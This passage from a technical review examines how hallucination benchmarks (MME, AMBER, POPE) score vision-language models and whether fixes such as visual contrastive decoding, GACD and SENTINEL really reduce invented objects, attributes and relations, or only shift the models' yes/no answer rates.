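In the MME paper, LLaVA scored 133.33 on position, the sum of its accuracy (76.67%, or 46 of 60 questions) and its accuracy+ (56.67%, or 17 of 30 images with both questions answered correctly). Those 17 images account for 34 of the correct answers, and the other 12 came from images where LLaVA got only one of the two questions right. Correcting the wrong answer on one of those 12 images would raise the score by 5 points to 138.33, and correcting two would raise it by 10.

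A different set of 30 images could also change the result considerably. If these 30 are a random sample, the standard error of LLaVA's position score is about 14 points. Comparing two methods on the same images is more precise than that error implies, because both are tested on the same easy and hard cases, but a difference of 5 or 10 points on one subset is still weak evidence.

Scores also vary between runs when models sample their answers at random. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding* averaged its MME results over five such runs. For Leng and colleagues' visual contrastive decoding on LLaVA-1.5, the total over all ten perception subtasks (out of 2,000) had a standard deviation of 33.4 points between runs. A single run could easily show a gain or loss of that size by chance.

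The subsets also leave different amounts of room for improvement. The best scores among the 30 models that Fu and colleagues tested in 2023 were 195 for existence, 185 for colour, 163.33 for count and 153.33 for position. Five models tied for the top existence score, each with one wrong answer out of 60. No fix could raise that score by more than 5 points, so a larger gain on count or position wouldn't show that the fix suited those error types better.

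### AMBER: descriptions and yes/no questions

AMBER begins with the instruction "Describe this image." Wang and colleagues score the description by comparing the objects it mentions with a list of those in the picture. Suppose a picture contains a dog, a bench, grass, a tree and a path, and the description mentions a dog, a bench and a ball. AMBER's four measures would be:

- CHAIR, the share of mentioned objects that are absent: 1 / 3
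- Cover, the share of listed objects that the description mentions: 2 / 5
- Hal, which is 1 if the description contains any absent object and 0 otherwise: 1
- Cog, the share of mentioned objects that are on a separate list of tempting but absent objects: 1 / 3 if "ball" is on it

AMBER covers 337 kinds of object, over four times as many as COCO. It also calculates CHAIR for each description and averages the results, rather than dividing all the wrong mentions by all the mentions. If one description mentions a single object that isn't in the image and another mentions nine that are, AMBER's method gives 50%, the average of 100% and 0%, while the other method gives 10%. CHAIR figures from different papers may therefore not be comparable, even for the same captions.

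Wang and colleagues note that the program that extracts objects can mistake the colour "orange" for a fruit, or count the "water" in "water bottle" as a hallucination. AMBER also doesn't use the descriptions to measure attribute or relation errors, which it tests only through yes/no questions.

Of those 14,216 questions, 4,924 are about existence, 7,628 about attributes and 1,664 about relations. The correct answer to every existence question is "no", and AMBER calculates precision and recall for "no" answers. Every "no" is therefore correct, which is why precision on existence is close to or exactly 100% for every model in Wang and colleagues' results. Recall on these questions equals accuracy.

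AMBER's existence score measures how well a model avoids confirming objects that aren't in the image, but doesn't penalize it for missing objects that are. A program that always answered "no" would therefore get a perfect score, even though it would deny that there was a dog in a picture of a dog. LLaVA-1.5's F1 on the existence questions was 83.3%.

The problem also affects the overall F1. For a given precision and recall, accuracy depends on the share of questions whose answer is "no", so we can calculate that share from the published figures. It is about half for attributes, 41% for relations and two-thirds overall. The table below gives the approximate scores of three programs that ignore the image.

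| Program | POPE F1 | MME subset, out of 200 | AMBER existence F1 | AMBER overall F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 67% | 50 | 0% | 0% |
| Always "no" | 0% | 50 | 100% | 80% |
| Random guess | 50% | 75 | 67% | 57% |

LLaVA-1.5's overall F1 on AMBER was 74.7%, lower than that of a program that always says "no". To guard against this, Wang and colleagues also report accuracy over all the questions, where LLaVA-1.5 scores 72.0% and the program about 66%. But the benchmark's summary measure, the AMBER Score, leaves out accuracy because it is the average of F1 and (100% − CHAIR).

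The overall F1 also depends mostly on existence questions. Recall counts only the questions whose answer is "no". Just over half of those are about existence, about 40% are about attributes, and only 7% are about relations. A fix that corrected many relation errors would therefore barely change overall recall.

GACD's results show why precision and recall are worth reading separately. Wang, Shen and colleagues report that on LLaVA-1.5, recall rose from 62.4% to 89.3% while precision fell from 93.2% to 82.9%, and F1 rose from 74.7% to 86.0%. Answering "no" more often would produce that pattern, although accuracy also rose, from 72.0% to 80.3%. The paper gives the same four figures for a different model without the fix, so one of the two rows may be a copying error.

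The attribute score also combines different abilities. LLaVA-1.5's F1 was 58.2% for states such as colour and shape, 70.6% for number and 82.1% for action. A fix could improve the attribute score considerably without helping with colour.

### How much room is left

ReactBench (Zhou et al., 2026) states that the best models increasingly saturate POPE and AMBER, scoring too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish them. The evidence of saturation is strongest for object existence. In Neuhaus and Hein's tests, a small model, PaliGemma2-3B, wrongly identified as present only 10 of the 1,500 absent objects in POPE's random set and 64 of those in the adversarial set.

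*SpecLook* reports more recent figures for a system that answers some questions after a single look at the image and examines it further for others. On POPE, 234 of the single-look answers were wrong by the original labels. Of these, 137 were right by the corrected labels and 41 were for ambiguous questions, which left 56 real mistakes. With the corrected labels, 98.0% of the single-look answers were right. The questions answered after a single look are probably the easier ones, so the figure for the whole test may be lower.

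Attributes and relations left more room for improvement than existence, at least when AMBER appeared. GPT-4V, the best model in Wang and colleagues' 2023 tests, had an F1 of 94.5% on existence, 82.2% on attributes and 83.2% on relations.

Models can score near-perfectly on these tests and still invent objects. Some of ReactBench's questions about erased objects are misleading, such as what the skateboard's missing wheels are made of. Qwen3.5-27B, a model from 2026, answered only 48.0% of the questions on erased objects correctly. Neuhaus and Hein recommend supplementing POPE with harder tests, such as DASH-B, which has the same format but uses absent objects that are harder to rule out.

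Researchers still use the older tests, often with older models. *Beyond Logits*, published in November 2026, reports POPE and MME results for LLaVA-1.5, an older model that leaves more room for a fix to show a gain. On POPE's adversarial set, GACD raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 80.9% to 83.5% but left the newer InternVL2 at 85.8%. POPE's original labels make it hard to tell how much InternVL2 could have improved. A model that agreed with Neuhaus and Hein's checkers on every clear question would score between about 84% and 94% on that set, depending on how it answered the ambiguous ones.

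## What the same fix gains on each error type

Gains reported in different papers are hard to compare because the papers use different models and settings. Comparing several fixes on one model and one benchmark is safer. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this, using the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 and AMBER's yes/no questions.

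### Five methods on one model

Peng and colleagues compared these methods:

- Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) subtracts the token scores that the model produces for a noisy copy of the image.
- DoLa does something similar inside the language model, subtracting scores computed from an earlier layer from those of the final layer.
- EFUF trains the model to make invented objects less likely and real ones more likely.
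- HA-DPO is preference training on pairs of answers about the same image, which GPT-4 has rewritten in a uniform style.
- SENTINEL, Peng and colleagues' own method, is preference training on sentences that the model wrote itself. Two object detectors check the sentences, and training favours those that mention only real objects over those with an invented one.

The first row of the table gives the unaltered model's F1, and the other rows give the change in points. State, number and action are the three kinds of attribute.

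| | Existence | State | Number | Action | All attributes | Relation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 82.4 | 57.7 | 69.9 | 81.1 | 64.0 | 67.7 | 74.1 |
| VCD | −1.3 | +4.1 | −2.4 | −0.2 | +1.6 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| DoLa | +5.2 | +4.4 | +2.9 | +1.3 | +3.5 | −11.4 | +3.7 |
| EFUF | +2.9 | −2.2 | −4.8 | −0.7 | −2.8 | −0.3 | +0.9 |
| HA-DPO | +5.8 | −1.2 | +8.6 | +1.2 | +2.1 | +1.0 | +3.9 |
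| SENTINEL | +6.3 | +3.6 | +4.9 | +1.0 | +3.6 | +2.9 | +5.2 |

With DoLa, existence F1 rose from 82.4% to 87.6% and the overall score from 74.1% to 77.8%, but relation F1 fell from 67.7% to 56.3%. Answering "no" to every relation question would score about 58%. The fall has little effect on the overall score because relation questions have little weight in it. F1 alone doesn't show whether the model accepted more false claims that two objects touch or denied more true ones.

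HA-DPO's overall score of 78.0% is almost the same as DoLa's, but it scored 5.7 points higher than DoLa on number and 5.6 points lower on state. HA-DPO gained 8.6 points on number and lost 1.2 on state.

EFUF improved on existence errors but got worse on every other type. This may be because it trains the model on which objects are real, which doesn't correct a wrong colour or count. But SENTINEL's training pairs also cover only whether objects exist, and it improved on every type. So the error type a method trains on doesn't determine which types will improve.

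Small differences in this table mean little. Wang and colleagues tested the same unaltered model when evaluating their own method, GACD, and measured a relation F1 of 66.1%, 1.6 points lower than in the table. VCD, EFUF and HA-DPO all changed the relation score by less than 1.6 points.

### Gains in F1 and gains in correct answers

Answering "no" more often can raise F1 on AMBER, so it also helps to count correct answers. Some of these gains look different by that measure.

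Precision on the existence questions is always 100%, so accuracy equals F1 / (2 − F1). SENTINEL raises F1 on these questions from 82.4% to 88.7%, which corresponds to a rise in accuracy from 70.1% to 79.7%, or about 470 more correct answers out of 4,924. Peng and colleagues report that accuracy over all 14,216 questions rose from 71.5% to 76.1%, or about 650 more correct answers. Attribute and relation questions therefore account for only about 180 of the extra correct answers, a gain of 2 points on those questions compared with nearly 10 on existence.

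The same calculation for HA-DPO gives about 430 more correct answers on existence but only about 380 more overall, so the model must have done slightly worse on attributes and relations together, even though its F1 rose on both. Accuracy on number may still have improved, but the 8.6-point gain in F1 isn't good evidence that the model learned to count.

Peng and colleagues also trained a model on HA-DPO's data combined with 6,000 of SENTINEL's pairs. Its F1 was 84.2%, about five points higher than with SENTINEL alone, but its accuracy was only half a point higher, at 76.6%. These figures imply that the model answered "no" to about 82% of the questions, although "no" was the correct answer to only about 66%.

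### Visual contrastive decoding on three models

Leng and colleagues tested VCD on MME's existence, count, position and colour subsets with three models. Each score below is the average of five runs, followed by their standard deviation. An asterisk marks changes of less than 5 points, the most one more correct answer can add.

| Model | Subset | Without VCD | With VCD | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
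| LLaVA-1.5 | Existence | 175.67 ± 7.51 | 184.66 ± 6.81 | +8.99 |
| | Count | 124.67 ± 19.59 | 138.33 ± 15.68 | +13.66 |
| | Position | 114.00 ± 9.32 | 128.67 ± 7.21 | +14.67 |
| | Colour | 151.00 ± 10.45 | 153.00 ± 7.58 | +2.00* |
| Qwen-VL | Existence | 155.00 ± 3.54 | 156.00 ± 6.52 | +1.00* |
| | Count | 127.67 ± 13.36 | 131.00 ± 6.19 | +3.33* |
| | Position | 131.67 ± 7.73 | 128.00 ± 3.61 | −3.67* |
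| | Colour | 173.00 ± 9.75 | 181.67 ± 5.14 | +8.67 |
| InstructBLIP | Existence | 141.00 ± 13.97 | 168.33 ± 11.55 | +27.33 |
| | Count | 75.33 ± 14.16 | 92.33 ± 8.47 | +17.00 |
| | Position | 66.67 ± 3.91 | 64.00 ± 6.73 | −2.67* |
| | Colour | 97.33 ± 16.94 | 123.00 ± 11.27 | +25.67 |

Scores for existence, count and colour rose for all three models, while position scores fell for Qwen-VL and InstructBLIP. Leng and colleagues suggest the models are weak at reasoning about position. But both falls are smaller than the effect of changing one answer, so they are better read as no effect than as harm.

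Variation between runs also makes several of the gains doubtful. Only four of the twelve changes are more than twice their standard error: position for LLaVA-1.5, and existence, count and colour for InstructBLIP.

LLaVA-1.5's gain on position also did not recur. *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal LLMs with Layer Contrastive Decoding* reports a new test of VCD on the same model and subsets, again averaged over five runs. Scores fell by 6.67 points on position and 1.00 on existence, but rose by 1.66 on count and 2.33 on colour. Results for captions conflict as well. For LLaVA-1.5's descriptions of AMBER images, Peng and colleagues found that VCD worsened CHAIR from 8.4% to 9.1%, while Wang and colleagues found that it improved CHAIR from 7.8% to 6.7%.

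The size of a gain also depends on how the unaltered model picks its words. Without VCD, LLaVA-1.5 scored 114.00 on position when Leng and colleagues used sampling. It scored 128.3 when Wang and colleagues used greedy decoding, almost exactly what Leng and colleagues measured with VCD.

### Do types improve because they have room to?

A simple explanation for the uneven gains is that a fix helps most where the model makes the most mistakes. Wang and colleagues' results for GACD offer a test because the five models they cover have very different starting scores. GACD uses gradients to measure how strongly each part of the input affects the next word, then amplifies the image's influence to match the text's. The table gives F1 on AMBER without and with GACD.

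| Model | Existence | State | Number | Action | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 82.3 → 88.7 | 72.8 → 76.2 | 57.0 → 77.4 | 78.7 → 82.6 | 52.1 → 68.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 82.9 → 96.4 | 57.6 → 75.7 | 70.6 → 80.7 | 81.6 → 86.6 | 66.1 → 67.8 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 85.8 → 94.6 | 62.8 → 79.1 | 75.3 → 77.0 | 82.5 → 85.9 | 69.0 → 75.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 96.3 → 96.3 | 78.5 → 78.6 | 80.4 → 81.4 | 82.6 → 84.7 | 68.9 → 68.6 |
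| InternVL2 | 95.0 → 95.0 | 81.8 → 82.0 | 82.5 → 83.1 | 88.6 → 88.9 | 74.5 → 77.5 |

Gains were generally larger where the starting score was lower, with a correlation of −0.68 across all 25 combinations of model and error type. LLaVA-1.6 and InternVL2, for example, already scored 95% or more on existence, and neither gained anything there.

Room to improve is much worse at predicting which error types improve within one model. LLaVA-1.5 had twice as much room to improve on relations as on existence, but it gained only 1.7 points on relations and 13.5 on existence. LLaVA-1.6 had 31 points of room on relations but lost 0.3 points.

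Peng and colleagues' table also counts against room to improve as the explanation. Existence had the highest starting score of any type, yet it gained the most with DoLa, EFUF and SENTINEL. All five methods started from the same scores, so room to improve can't explain why the number score rose by 8.6 points with HA-DPO and fell by 4.8 with EFUF.

Even InternVL2's result on existence is weaker support than it seems, although the model still got about 460 of those questions wrong. GACD amplifies the image only when the text has more influence on the answer. Wang and colleagues found that in InternVL2, the image already had more than half of the influence on answers to POPE's questions, which are also about existence. GACD was therefore unlikely to change many answers.

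Part of the correlation also comes from using F1, because models that answer "yes" too often start with low scores and can raise them by answering "no" more often. For LLaVA-1.5 on relation questions, GACD raised F1 slightly but lowered accuracy from 71.8% to 61.5%, or about 170 more wrong answers. The published precision and recall imply that the share of "no" answers rose from 41% to 77%, although 41% was already about right. Using accuracy instead of F1 for all 25 combinations weakens the correlation to −0.48.

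(The results by type also help with a doubt about GACD's overall figures for LLaVA-1.5, which are identical to those for the unaltered LLaVA-1.6. The separate types do add up to LLaVA-1.5's reported accuracy of 80.3%, so any copying error is probably in the row for LLaVA-1.6.)

A model's room to improve may still help predict whether it gains from a fix. *SAVAA* (2026) reports AMBER results for the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, which had an overall F1 of 91.74% without any fix. Three earlier methods lowered this to between 90.93% and 91.63%. SAVAA's method left it at 91.74%, but reduced CHAIR in descriptions from 7.66% to 6.74%.

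### A difficult case for the reweighting hypothesis

GACD adjusts only token scores, but it raised InstructBLIP's accuracy by 15.2 points on number, 9.8 on existence and 9.2 on relations. These results fit poorly with the idea that a fix which only reweights evidence should help less with counts and relations than with existence. More frequent "no" answers can't explain the gains on number and relations, because precision rose on both. InstructBLIP may have had useful information about counts that it wasn't using.

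However, the gain did not carry over to MME, where GACD left InstructBLIP at 55.0 on count and 50.0 on position. Always answering "yes" would score about the same, so the model had plenty of room to improve. AMBER is the stronger evidence because it has far more number questions than MME's 60 count questions. Still, a fix that corrects 15% of the answers on one counting test should have some effect on another.

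### Patterns that recur

The fixes most often improve existence scores. Four of the five methods in Peng and colleagues' table did so, as did GACD on the three models that started below 90%. SENTINEL also raised existence F1 by 7.6 points on the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5.

POPE is a better check that such gains don't come just from answering "no" more often, because half of the objects it asks about are present. *PatchGate* (2026) describes a method that uses the model's own image features to list likely objects, then adjusts the scores to match. On POPE, it raised LLaVA-1.5's precision from 88.5% to 90.5% and its recall from 73.7% to 88.9%. The model therefore found more of the objects that were present without wrongly saying "yes" to a larger share of the absent ones. According to the paper, the method doesn't directly address attributes, relations or counts, and it may remove some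 descriptive detail from captions.

VCD improves appearance scores fairly consistently. It raised AMBER's state score by 4.1 points on the smaller LLaVA-1.5 and by 3.0 on the larger one. MME's colour score rose for all three models that Leng and colleagues tested and for all three in the layer contrastive decoding paper. Two of the colour gains are smaller than the difference one changed answer would make, but eight rises in eight comparisons are unlikely to be due to chance alone.

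The results for counting are less consistent. VCD lowered AMBER's number score on both sizes of LLaVA-1.5, by 2.4 and 0.6 points, but raised MME's count score for every model Leng and colleagues tested. In the later test, the count score rose for two models and fell for one, by 3 points or less each time. Preference training looks more promising, since SENTINEL raised number F1 by 7.4 points on the larger LLaVA-1.5 as well. HA-DPO's results suggest, though, that accuracy may not have risen as much as F1.

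Position and relations also show no stable pattern. GACD left MME's position score unchanged on all three models that Wang and colleagues tested. Layer contrastive decoding, which also adjusts only token scores, raised it by 3.34 to 15.66 points on all three models in its own tests. DoLa greatly lowered the score on AMBER's relation questions, but it raised the spatial awareness score from 25.9 to 26.9 on MM-Vet, a small set of open questions that GPT-4 grades.

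Wang and colleagues also tested GACD on MMBench, a multiple-choice benchmark where a tendency to say "no" gives no advantage. LLaVA-1.5 improved from 68.5% to 73.2% on questions about the image as a whole, but fell from 69.6% to 62.6% on questions about the details of one object and from 57.7% to 53.0% on questions involving several objects. mPLUG-Owl2's scores moved in the same directions. A stronger influence from the image may therefore help a model recognise a scene but not its parts. That would reduce existence errors more than other types, since Lan and colleagues' tests with altered pictures suggest that models can answer many existence questions from the general scene.

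## Object existence: contrastive decoding and the source of its gains

Most published fixes for hallucination target invented objects. These errors are the easiest to score, because a program can check them against existing object labels. They also seemed to have a simple cause. Li and colleagues had found that models tend to invent common objects, which suggested that the errors came from patterns learned in training. If so, subtracting the influence of those patterns from the token scores might remove the errors without retraining. Contrastive decoding is designed to do this, and many later papers compare their methods with visual contrastive decoding (VCD).

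### How visual contrastive decoding works

VCD first degrades the picture. Leng and colleagues add a small amount of random noise 999 times for POPE's questions or 500 times for MME's. They expect the model to rely more on associations learned in training when the picture is unclear. In one example, the picture shows a black banana among other fruit. As the noise increases, the probability of "black" falls, and "yellow" or "green" becomes the more likely answer.

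At each step, the model scores every possible next token twice, once with the real picture and once with the noisy one. VCD combines the two scores:

contrastive score = (1 + α) × score with real picture − α × score with noisy picture

The number α sets the strength of the correction. It is usually 1, so the result is twice the real score minus the noisy score.

Suppose a photograph shows a table with plates but no fork, and the model is asked whether there is a fork. With the real picture, "yes" has a logit of 1.0 and "no" has 0.5, so the model gives the wrong answer, "yes", a probability of 62%. With the noisy picture, the model relies mostly on learned associations, and the logits are 1.5 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The contrastive score for "yes" is 2 × 1.0 − 1.5 = 0.5, and for "no" it is 2 × 0.5 − 0 = 1.0. The probability of "yes" falls to 38%, so greedy decoding now correctly answers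 "no".

This works only if the noise makes the model more likely to say "yes". If the noise hides the table as well, the model may say "no" because it can't find a fork. With noisy logits of 0 for "yes" and 1.5 for "no", for example, the contrastive scores are 2.0 and −0.5, and the probability of the wrong answer rises to 92%.

The subtraction can also favor nonsensical tokens. A token with a logit of −3 for the real picture and −8 for the noisy one would score 2 × (−3) + 8 = 2, ahead of both sensible answers in the first example. VCD therefore adds a plausibility constraint that discards any token whose original probability is less than β times that of the top token, where β is usually 0.1.

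As a side effect, the constraint can stop the model from sampling a wrong answer. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) gives the example of a picture without a cell phone. Asked whether there was one, LLaVA-1.5 gave "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. The cut-off is a tenth of 91.2%, or 9.12%, so the constraint removes "yes". Without the constraint, sampling would produce the wrong answer in about 9 runs out of 100, and with it, sampling never does. The subtraction plays no part in this improvement. When there are only two candidates, the constraint removes the less likely one whenever the model gives the other more than about 91%.

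The constraint can also prevent the subtraction from correcting an answer. Its 91% probability cutoff corresponds to a lead of about 2.3 between the two logits. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports a median lead of 3.16 when LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" to POPE's questions. In more than half of those cases, the constraint would discard "no" before the subtraction could change the answer.

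Other versions of contrastive decoding differ mainly in what they subtract. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) describe three in *CONCOR*. Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) subtracts the model's output when it is given the picture but told that it is a confused object detector. Self-introspective decoding (SID) subtracts the output when the model is given only the visual tokens that received the least attention in an early layer, and AvisC subtracts the output when it is given only those that received unusually high attention.

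### Sampling as a weak baseline

Leng and colleagues report that VCD raised F1 on POPE by up to 7.4 points. Their main results compare sampling with and without VCD. On POPE's random set, VCD raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 83.29% to 87.73%. With greedy decoding, which they test in their supplement, VCD raised accuracy from 87.10% to 88.49%. Switching from sampling to greedy decoding without VCD therefore gained 3.8 points, compared with the 4.4 points gained by adding VCD to sampling. Adding VCD to greedy decoding gained another 1.4 points.

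Even this smaller gain came from finding more real objects, not from inventing fewer. With greedy decoding, VCD raised recall from 76.29% to 84.56% but lowered precision from 97.33% to 91.78%. Over the set's 3,000 questions, the model found about 124 more real objects but also said "yes" to about 114 absent ones, up from 31. Accuracy rose because the model recovered more overlooked objects than it added invented ones.

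Leng and colleagues also kept the subtraction fixed and varied the constraint. On MME's ten perception subtasks, LLaVA-1.5 scored 1,279 with plain sampling and 1,299 with the subtraction but no constraint, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. The score rose to 1,341 with β at 0.1 and 1,474 with β at 0.5. Yin and colleagues measured 1,475 for the same model with greedy decoding and no subtraction. Tightening the constraint seems to have recovered the score that greedy decoding gives on its own.

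To isolate this effect, Yin and colleagues applied the constraint to ordinary sampling without subtraction. They used POPE questions on COCO and GQA, another image dataset. On GQA's popular set, the constraint alone raised LLaVA-1.5 from 77.3% to 78.6%, almost the same as VCD's 78.7%. On GQA's adversarial set, the constraint alone reached 76.3% and VCD reached 76.4%.

Their conclusion that the constraint accounts for nearly all of the gains is too strong. On COCO's random set, the constraint added 1.8 points to sampling, while VCD added 4.2. The constraint closed only about half of the gap between sampling (83.6%) and greedy decoding (87.1%), because it leaves both answers available whenever the model gives the likelier one a probability below about 91%.

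Caption results provide weaker evidence that the subtraction helps. Bendre and colleagues had three models describe 500 COCO pictures in detail. The table gives CHAIRs, the percentage of captions with at least one invented object. VCD and SID both include the constraint.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
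| SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Sampling with the constraint only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding had the lowest rate of invented objects on every model. Removing the subtraction from VCD and keeping only its constraint reduced the rate by 3.8 to 5.3 points, so the subtraction appears to have added invented objects. Subtraction improved on the constraint alone only for SID on LLaVA-1.5.

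At its usual setting (β = 0.1), however, the constraint removes unlikely words, some of which name objects that aren't there, without turning long captions into greedy ones. Bendre and colleagues compared the words in LLaVA-1.5's sampled answers with those in its greedy answers, using a score that is 1 when both contain the same set of words. The score was 0.339 for plain sampling, 0.405 with β at 0.1 and 0.968 with β at 1.

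Removing the constraint isn't a solution either, because the subtraction can damage the text. *Beyond Logits* reports that on the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, VCD gave malformed output, including endless strings of non-English tokens, for 12.8% of POPE's questions and 69.2% of MME's. According to the paper, the subtraction lowered the probability of the token that ends an answer until the constraint discarded it. The paper's method applies the subtraction to attention instead and produced no malformed output. It also reduced CHAIRs on this model from 23.2% to 20.8%, but the paper's experiments use sampling by default, so the result still needs a comparison with greedy decoding.

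### More "yes" answers

With greedy decoding, the constraint makes no difference unless the subtraction changes the order of the candidates, so any remaining gain must come from the subtraction. Yin and colleagues used greedy decoding to compare LLaVA-1.5 with and without VCD on nine sets of POPE questions, three each from COCO, GQA and A-OKVQA.

| Question set | Accuracy, greedy | Accuracy, VCD | Change | Yes rate, greedy → VCD |
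|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO random | 87.1% | 88.6% | +1.5 | 39.2% → 46.4% |
| COCO popular | 85.8% | 86.2% | +0.4 | 40.4% → 48.8% |
| COCO adversarial | 83.6% | 81.9% | −1.7 | 42.6% → 53.1% |
| A-OKVQA random | 88.6% | 86.8% | −1.8 | 45.1% → 52.0% |
| A-OKVQA popular | 85.2% | 82.6% | −2.6 | 48.5% → 56.2% |
| A-OKVQA adversarial | 78.8% | 75.5% | −3.3 | 54.9% → 63.6% |
| GQA random | 89.4% | 88.0% | −1.4 | 45.5% → 53.6% |
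| GQA popular | 84.0% | 82.5% | −1.5 | 50.8% → 59.1% |
| GQA adversarial | 80.9% | 78.0% | −2.9 | 53.9% → 63.3% |

VCD raised the yes rate by 7 to 11 points on all nine sets but raised accuracy on only two. Average accuracy fell by 1.5 points, although a test on COCO's random set alone would have shown an improvement. The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of test set. On GQA's adversarial questions, VCD scored 2.9 points below greedy decoding but 1.3 points above sampling.

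Yin and colleagues attribute the gains to balance. On COCO, the model answers "yes" too rarely, and VCD happens to push its answers towards POPE's even split of "yes" and "no". Balance can't fully explain the results, because on COCO's adversarial set and the random sets of the other two collections, VCD brought the yes rate closer to 50% and accuracy still fell. An extra "yes" is correct only when the object is present, so the effect on accuracy depends on how many of the changed answers are about objects in the image. The adversarial questions ask about plausible but absent objects, so an extra "yes" is more likely to be wrong there.

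Contrastive decoding pushes the model towards "yes" because it subtracts the scores from a noisy picture, and the noise makes "no" more likely. Yin and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 on the noisy pictures alone. On COCO's random set, it answered "yes" 28.2% of the time, compared with 39.2% for the clear pictures, and its accuracy was 76.7%. It missed real objects more often, as in the second version of the fork example.

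Leng and colleagues interpreted the drop in POPE scores on noisier pictures as a sign of more hallucination. But a model also loses points on POPE when it overlooks a real object, so the drop alone doesn't show that hallucination increased. In another of Yin and colleagues' examples, LLaVA-1.5 wrongly counted four uncut fruits in a picture. Its count fell to three, two and then zero as the noise increased, but VCD still produced "four". Yin and colleagues suggest that the model hadn't connected the word "uncut" with the picture, an error that subtracting a language prior wouldn't correct.

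*Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) describes a similar division among invented objects. In one example, a model misreads folds of clothing as a handbag, and masking the area that had most of the model's attention removes the handbag from the description. In another, the model reports a microwave in a kitchen because of a learned association between kitchens and microwaves, and the same kind of masking doesn't remove it. VCD could in principle correct the microwave error, provided the noisy picture is still recognisable as a kitchen, but it has no obvious way to correct the handbag error.

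To test what a POPE gain proves, Yin and colleagues built two sham methods that do nothing to address hallucination. One adds an instruction to answer "yes" if possible. The other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close. On COCO's random set, these raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 87.1% to 87.6% and 89.6% respectively, compared with 88.6% for VCD. On the 13-billion-parameter version, both beat VCD, with 90.2% and 90.0% against 89.2%. VCD could therefore have gained accuracy on POPE in the same way as the sham methods, though similar scores don't prove that it did.

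### Whether the correction depends on the error

A useful correction should push the model towards "no" more strongly when the object is absent than when it is present. Bendre and colleagues tested this inside LLaVA-1.5, using all 9,000 of POPE's COCO questions. They first trained probes to predict from the hidden states whether the object was in the picture. By layer 8 of 32, a probe scored 0.958, where 0.5 is chance. The model therefore has the information needed to correct many existence errors well before it answers, so these errors should be a favourable case for methods that only reweight evidence.

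They then took the questions the model had answered "yes" to, of which roughly 260 concerned absent objects and 3,453 concerned present ones. For each question, they measured how much the subtraction changed the lead of "yes" over "no". Their selectivity score is the chance that a randomly chosen absent object gets a stronger push towards "no" than a randomly chosen present one, so 0.5 means the push is unrelated to whether the answer was wrong.

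| Method | Selectivity | Average shift, absent objects | Average shift, present objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 0.523 | +3.32 | +3.60 |
| ICD | 0.639 | −0.17 | −0.06 |
| SID | 0.691 | +1.61 | +3.11 |

Positive numbers are shifts towards "yes". VCD pushed 96.5% of the wrong answers further in the wrong direction, almost as strongly as it pushed the right answers. An artificial correction based on the probe's predictions scored 0.885, so the test could detect a real effect.

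Bendre and colleagues suggest that the information about the object cancels out because the degraded run contains it too. Their explanation is plausible for ICD, which leaves the picture intact, and a probe on its misled run still scored 0.940. It is less convincing for VCD, where the probe scored only 0.777 on the noisy run.

They also replaced the subtraction with a single number, adding the same amount to the lead of "yes" on every question. The best value, 0.84, gave an accuracy of 86.86%, compared with 85.49% for greedy decoding alone, 85.04% for VCD and 85.89% for SID. The researchers chose 0.84 by trying many values on the same questions, which gives it a small advantage. But using VCD's average shift, 1.23, required no such search and still gave 86.48%. VCD's shift varies from question to question, and any information about the picture would have to be in that variation. The variation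 lowered VCD's accuracy by 1.4 points.

For captions, the researchers replaced the subtraction with random numbers that had the same average and spread. With VCD's constraint still in place, LLaVA-1.5's CHAIRs fell from 57.2% to 51.4%, close to the 53.4% for the constraint without any subtraction. Random noise is unlikely to remedy hallucination, and these numbers were typically within 0.4 of zero, so they probably left most of the model's choices unchanged.

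The evidence against SID is weaker. Its push towards "yes" was about twice as strong for real objects as for absent ones. Whether an answer was a hallucination explained less than 3% of the variation in the push, which Bendre and colleagues consider too little to be useful. But only 7% of the "yes" answers were hallucinations, and a difference between a very small group and a large one can't explain much of the total variation. The stronger argument is that replacing the push with its average, +0.63, raised accuracy to 86.43%, so whatever information the push contained did not improve the answers on POPE.

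SID also looks better in captions if we compare its effects on real and invented objects. Bendre and colleagues recorded how the subtraction changed the logits of objects among the ten likeliest next tokens. They looked for a rise for real objects and a fall for invented ones, and found this clearly only for SID on LLaVA-1.5. SID raised real objects by an average of 0.57 and invented ones by 0.23 on Qwen2.5-VL, and by 1.08 and 0.43 on InternVL3. They count these two results as failures because both kinds of object rose. But softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a smaller rise for invented objects can still make them less likely. VCD's average changes for real and invented objects were within 0.1 of each other on all three models.

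### Choosing between objects

Chen and colleagues use this relative comparison in CONCOR. Each of its 2,000 main questions shows a COCO picture and lists five objects, only one of which is in the picture. Of the four absent objects, two are chosen as tempting answers because they often appear with things in the picture, one is unlikely in such a scene, and one is random. In one example, the backpack is present and the absent objects are a person, a dining table, a zebra and a sink. The model answers with a letter, and the researchers ask each question five times so that every object appears once under each letter.

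They record the scores before the plausibility constraint removes anything, and calculate how much the subtraction changes the true object's lead over the others. A general push towards "yes" can't help here because "yes" isn't an option. The results for LLaVA-1.5 were:

| Method | Average change in the true object's lead | Questions where the lead grew | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | – | – | 71.1% |
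| VCD | −0.03 | 41.6% | 69.2% |
| ICD | +0.39 | 93.6% | 77.5% |
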